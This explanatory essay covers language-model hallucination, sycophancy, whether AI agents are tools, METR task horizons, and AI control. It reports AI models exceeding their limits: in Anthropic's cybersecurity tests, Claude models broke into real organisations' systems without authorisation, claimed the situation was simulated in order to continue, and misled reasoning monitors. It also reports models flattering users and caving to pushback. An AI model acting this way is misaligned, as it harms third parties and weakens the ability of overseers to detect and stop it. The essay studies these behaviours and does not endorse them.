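A speaker who vouches for what they say should admit it when they don't know. Both stages of training make this difficult for a language model.

In pretraining, the model learns to continue text, and a biography that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date. The model can learn the right date for a famous person, but when a birthday appears only once in the training text, there is no pattern to learn, because nothing else about a person reveals their birthday. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically that if a fifth of such facts appear just once, a well-trained base model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of them wrong. They asked one leading model for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

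Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". More generally, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and declining earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering, which is positive when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty (k = 0), it should always guess, however unlikely it is to be right. With k = 1 it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with k = 3 only if it is at least 75% sure. Students face the same incentives in multiple-choice exams, which is why some exams deduct marks for wrong answers.

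To decline at the right moment, a model also needs some measure of its own uncertainty. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, meaning that answers it rated about 70% likely to be correct were right about 70% of the time. The base model therefore had such a measure, at least on that exam, but post-training made its calibration much worse.

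### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis (2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Its main score penalizes wrong guesses by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. When it came out in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

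Suppose for simplicity that each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The rate then determines what happens to the other 40.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 60 | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 60 | 4 | 36 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |

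A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. The last column is closer to what a user would experience, though all four figures would be lower on easier questions. The models also differ in how many questions they answer correctly, and only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more correctly than Astra.

A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate isn't always a good sign. Artificial Analysis lists one of the lowest rates, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows very little. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, more than any other model at the time, but its overall score was only 43, which implies about 24 wrong answers and only about nine refusals in every 100 questions.

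Knowledge and restraint can improve separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. The rate also varies widely among leading models, which suggests that frequent guessing results from how developers train them and is avoidable.

Nobody seems to have given people the same test, but people are often overconfident too. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained certain quantities. The true values should have fallen outside those ranges 2% of the time, but they did so more than 40% of the time. Still, most people asked for a stranger's birthday would say they don't know it.

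### Giving way to the user

Models also have difficulty standing by a claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) replied to models' correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. They traced part of the problem to the human judgements used in training, in which agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas.

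A model should change its answer when it is wrong, so counting changes isn't enough to measure sycophancy. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed them in 58.2% of cases. In 43.5% of cases they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in 14.7% from a right answer to a wrong one. Even the corrections may reflect deference, because a model that agreed with every objection would also correct its mistakes whenever the user was right.

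In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models descriptions of what users had done in personal matters. They found that the models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Some of the users had described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The closest human evidence on matters of fact comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about 37% of the time. When only one other person disagreed with them, they nearly always kept to the right answer. A chatbot also faces only one person, and Claude 1.3 gave in far more readily than Asch's participants did in that situation. But Asch's participants could see the lines, and people might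 give in much more readily on a medical question. These models are also between one and three years old, and newer ones may give in less.

Models can also err in the opposite direction. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*, had users state a belief and then ask whether they held it. GPT-4o confirmed that they did 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. In many of the other cases, it seems to have corrected the claim instead of answering whether the user believed it.

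## Whether "mere tool" describes systems that act

When a chatbot guesses wrong, the user gets a false sentence and can decide what to do about it, but an agent may act on its wrong guess before anyone reads it. That is a reason to ask whether "tool" is still the right word for an agent, and the answer depends on what people mean by "tool".

Someone who says AI is just a tool may be describing it, as they would a hammer. They may be recommending that companies build and governments regulate AI in ways that keep people in control. Or they may mean that a person or company must be held accountable when something goes wrong.

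The recommendation and the point about responsibility can both be right even if "mere tool" is the wrong description. A guide dog finds its own way around obstacles and will refuse an order to walk in front of a car, so it isn't a tool in the way a white cane is. Trainers still teach guide dogs to work under a handler's direction, and the law in many places makes owners pay for harm their dogs do. Employers often have to pay for harm done by their employees, who aren't tools either. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal could hold the airline to its chatbot's promise without deciding whether the chatbot understood anything.

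The recommendation that people should be able to stop using these systems makes more sense if "mere tool" is a partly false description of them, because nobody needs to recommend this for an ordinary tool such as a hammer.

### Four tests

A tool, in the sense used here, is a thing whose user supplies the goal, the steps and the corrections. To judge whether a system is a tool, it helps to ask who supplies each of these and who deals with situations that neither the user nor the designer foresaw. The second question matters because designers can build in steps and corrections beforehand. A thermostat turns on the heating by itself when a room is cold, but its designer foresaw everything it would do, and if someone leaves a window open in January, it just keeps heating.

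| | Calculator | Chat reply | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | User | User | User sets the main goal, agent sets many smaller ones |
| Who chooses the steps? | User and designer | Mostly the model | Agent |
| Who notices errors? | User | Mostly the user | Often the agent, sometimes a checking program or a person |
| Who handles what nobody foresaw? | User | User, in the next message | Agent, unless someone steps in |

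Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website loads slowly. The agent measures the loading times, shrinks the images in case they are the cause, measures again, finds no improvement and then checks the database. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the program that runs this loop a harness. The harness writes the model's prompts, runs the software specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model.

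The answers in the table depend on how a model is set up. The same model can answer one question in a chat window or run for a day in a harness, and an agent whose user approves every command is somewhat more like the calculator. The agent's most tool-like entry is its goal, which comes from someone else, but that doesn't make it a tool, since electricians also work on houses that other people choose.

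### The case for calling them tools

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents in the making. The price of wheat sums up what thousands of farmers and buyers know about harvests and demand, but leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing into a form that people can search and recombine. (Lederman and Mahowald start from a similar idea in their account of meaning.) On this view, we should ask the same questions about models that people once had to ask about print, such as who gains from them and what institutions can correct their errors.

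This account explains well where a model's abilities come from, and it also shows a limit of the four tests. A market reacts to a drought that nobody foresaw, through steps nobody planned, yet few people would call it an agent. So a system can fail to be a tool without being anything like a person. The same comparison also makes "mere tool" a poor description, because nobody wields a market as they wield a hammer. The account fits a model better than it fits an agent. A library holds the knowledge needed to repair a website, but unlike an agent, it doesn't try a repair, see it fail and try another.

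Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for the recommendation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean something like electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades because factories had to reorganise their work around it. They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a proposal for how to treat it, and they think AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. They argue that a capable system isn't automatically powerful, but gets power when people connect it to things and give it permissions. Engineers already have ways to limit that power, such as granting a program only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in cut-outs. Most of this advice would make equal sense for a system that plans its own steps.

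The linguist Emily Bender objects to the term "AI" in the sentence "AI is a tool". She argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label for the varied projects in a funding proposal, and people now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend films and generate text. This is a good reason to test one kind of system at a time. It counts equally against claiming that AI as a whole is a tool and claiming that it is not.

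Bender also argues, with the sociologist Alex Hanna, that talk of thinking machines serves the people who sell them. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) calls AI a "con", as Horgan recounts in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, they trace the hype back to the beginning of the research field. They are right that companies profit when customers overestimate a product. A company's description of its own system is therefore weak evidence, but it could still be true, so we need to check it against what the system does.

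### What makes something an agent

Millière and Buckner report two recent philosophical accounts of agency. Patrick Butlin (2025) defines an agent as a system that can learn to choose actions because they help it reach a goal several steps later. He calls this sensitivity to "instrumental value". For example, an agent repairing a website might first write a test that nobody asked for, because the test will later show whether the repair worked. Millière and Buckner think many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard.

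Butlin requires more for a system to have desires. It must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired them as a coherent set through learning. Most current agents do not meet these requirements because their designers specify the goals.

A system can be an agent in Butlin's sense and still be a tool. A chess program that has learned to give up a piece now for a win later seems to qualify as an agent, and people use chess programs as tools. Meeting the criterion mainly shows that the system itself selects the steps, which is one of the four tests.

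Leonard Dung (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Language models pursued goals to some extent, but scored low on autonomy, because they needed prompts, and on efficacy, because they couldn't act directly on the physical world. Overall, they were more like passive tools than agents that act on their own initiative.

Millière and Buckner repeated that judgement in 2026, but it fits a chatbot of 2024 much better than a current agent. A chatbot stops after each reply and waits. An agent also needs a prompt to start, but may then work for many hours. The low score for efficacy fits current agents even less well. Most agents still have no body, but they affect the world as a person working entirely through a computer does, by changing files, running experiments and using other people's computers over the internet.

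In the largest known example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did about a hundred years of continuous work. No person could have supplied the steps, or even read them. But people chose the problem, and mathematicians had stated it exactly long before. A computer could also check the finished proof, so catching the final errors didn't depend on the agents' judgement. The run is strong evidence that the agents chose the steps, but almost no evidence about whether agents can choose goals worth pursuing.

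### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how hard a task agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do each task against the clock. METR then fits a curve that predicts how often an agent succeeds at tasks of each length, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

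Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t = h. With a horizon of 40 hours and β = 1 (a value chosen for illustration), the agent would succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. For important work done without supervision, the shorter task lengths that an agent can handle reliably matter more than its 50% horizon.

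*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave models such as OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures fit together fairly well. Forty hours is about 22 times 110 minutes, and Astra came out about 17 months after o3, which implies one doubling every 3.8 months. However, METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

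The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that couldn't detect its own mistakes would rarely finish a week-long task.

A horizon of 40 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelance contractor on the first day, and the tasks in its standard set are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of an employee's job.

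The exact figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

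The numbers are far lower on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which suggests that the task length at which they succeed half the time is roughly a few hours, not a week. They were good at checking training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks related to running finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that projections based on METR's data exceed the task length for OpenAI's internal work by a factor of 33, and for Google's by 41.

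Part of this gap may come from how task length is measured. Someone who knows a company's code might fix in three hours what takes a newcomer several days, so a three-hour task at OpenAI could be a long one by METR's measure. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because agents also do badly where quality is a matter of judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

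METR's update also included open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

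Agents now choose the steps and catch many of their own errors in work that would take a person hours or days. They are much weaker at deciding what is worth doing and judging whether the result is good, and people still treat them more like tools for those jobs.

### Misjudging whether a situation is real

In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a Claude model has to get into a practice system and find hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet, which nobody at Anthropic had foreseen. In four incidents, models gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no person taking part.

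Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything around them was part of a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it shouldn't have relied on the models' statements about their beliefs. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

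The evidence is best for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results it had received during the incident, without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but did so less often in the middle of a task. The researchers also restarted the run from various points with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

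Other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. When it later realised its error, it stopped at once, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

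People also explain away evidence that they should stop, and nobody has put people through the same exercise. But these incidents show how much depends on an agent when something unforeseen happens. The models had to recognize that the situation was real, which the user would have had to do with a calculator. Mostly they didn't, or they did and continued anyway.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, by contrast, argue in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?", 2026) that the hacking incidents of 2026 were essentially security failures, and that the phrase "rogue model" shifts blame from a company to its product. Anthropic partly agrees, and believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

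However, an open connection doesn't explain what the models did with it. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time under the same conditions. These figures may not carry over to real situations, since the models wrote, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

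The models' choices therefore helped to cause the harm, but Anthropic is no less responsible for it. The company ran the models without their usual safeguards, and it discovered the first three incidents only by searching about 141,000 records afterwards. Gebru and Bender are right about who is responsible for the damage, but they don't need to deny that the models' behaviour mattered. An injured customer can likewise hold a company responsible for a careless employee's actions without denying that the employee made choices.

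The assessment also supports the "mere tool" view on one point. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases the models tried to abandon the task. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

### How the makers talk about control

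The companies now describe their systems in terms that would be odd for a tool. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It stresses that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. This fits the measurements fairly well, since agents carry out the steps while people set the goals. Companies that sell these systems also have a commercial reason to call one an "intern" rather than a "program".

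Microsoft puts more weight on control. On 14 September it published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, which should guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

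The draft recommends that people govern these systems somewhat as they govern tools, but its rules would be pointless for an actual tool. Only a system that can find its own way to a goal needs to be told to give up rather than break a rule. In the Anthropic incidents, a model that followed this instruction would have stopped when it could find no permitted way to finish.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports his argument that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's influence. Banks limit what each employee can do, keep records and require a second signature for large payments, rather than relying on good character alone. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop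 a model in the middle of a task. That helps only if someone notices in time that the model should stop, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may not notice. When Anthropic tried such monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the situation was simulated.
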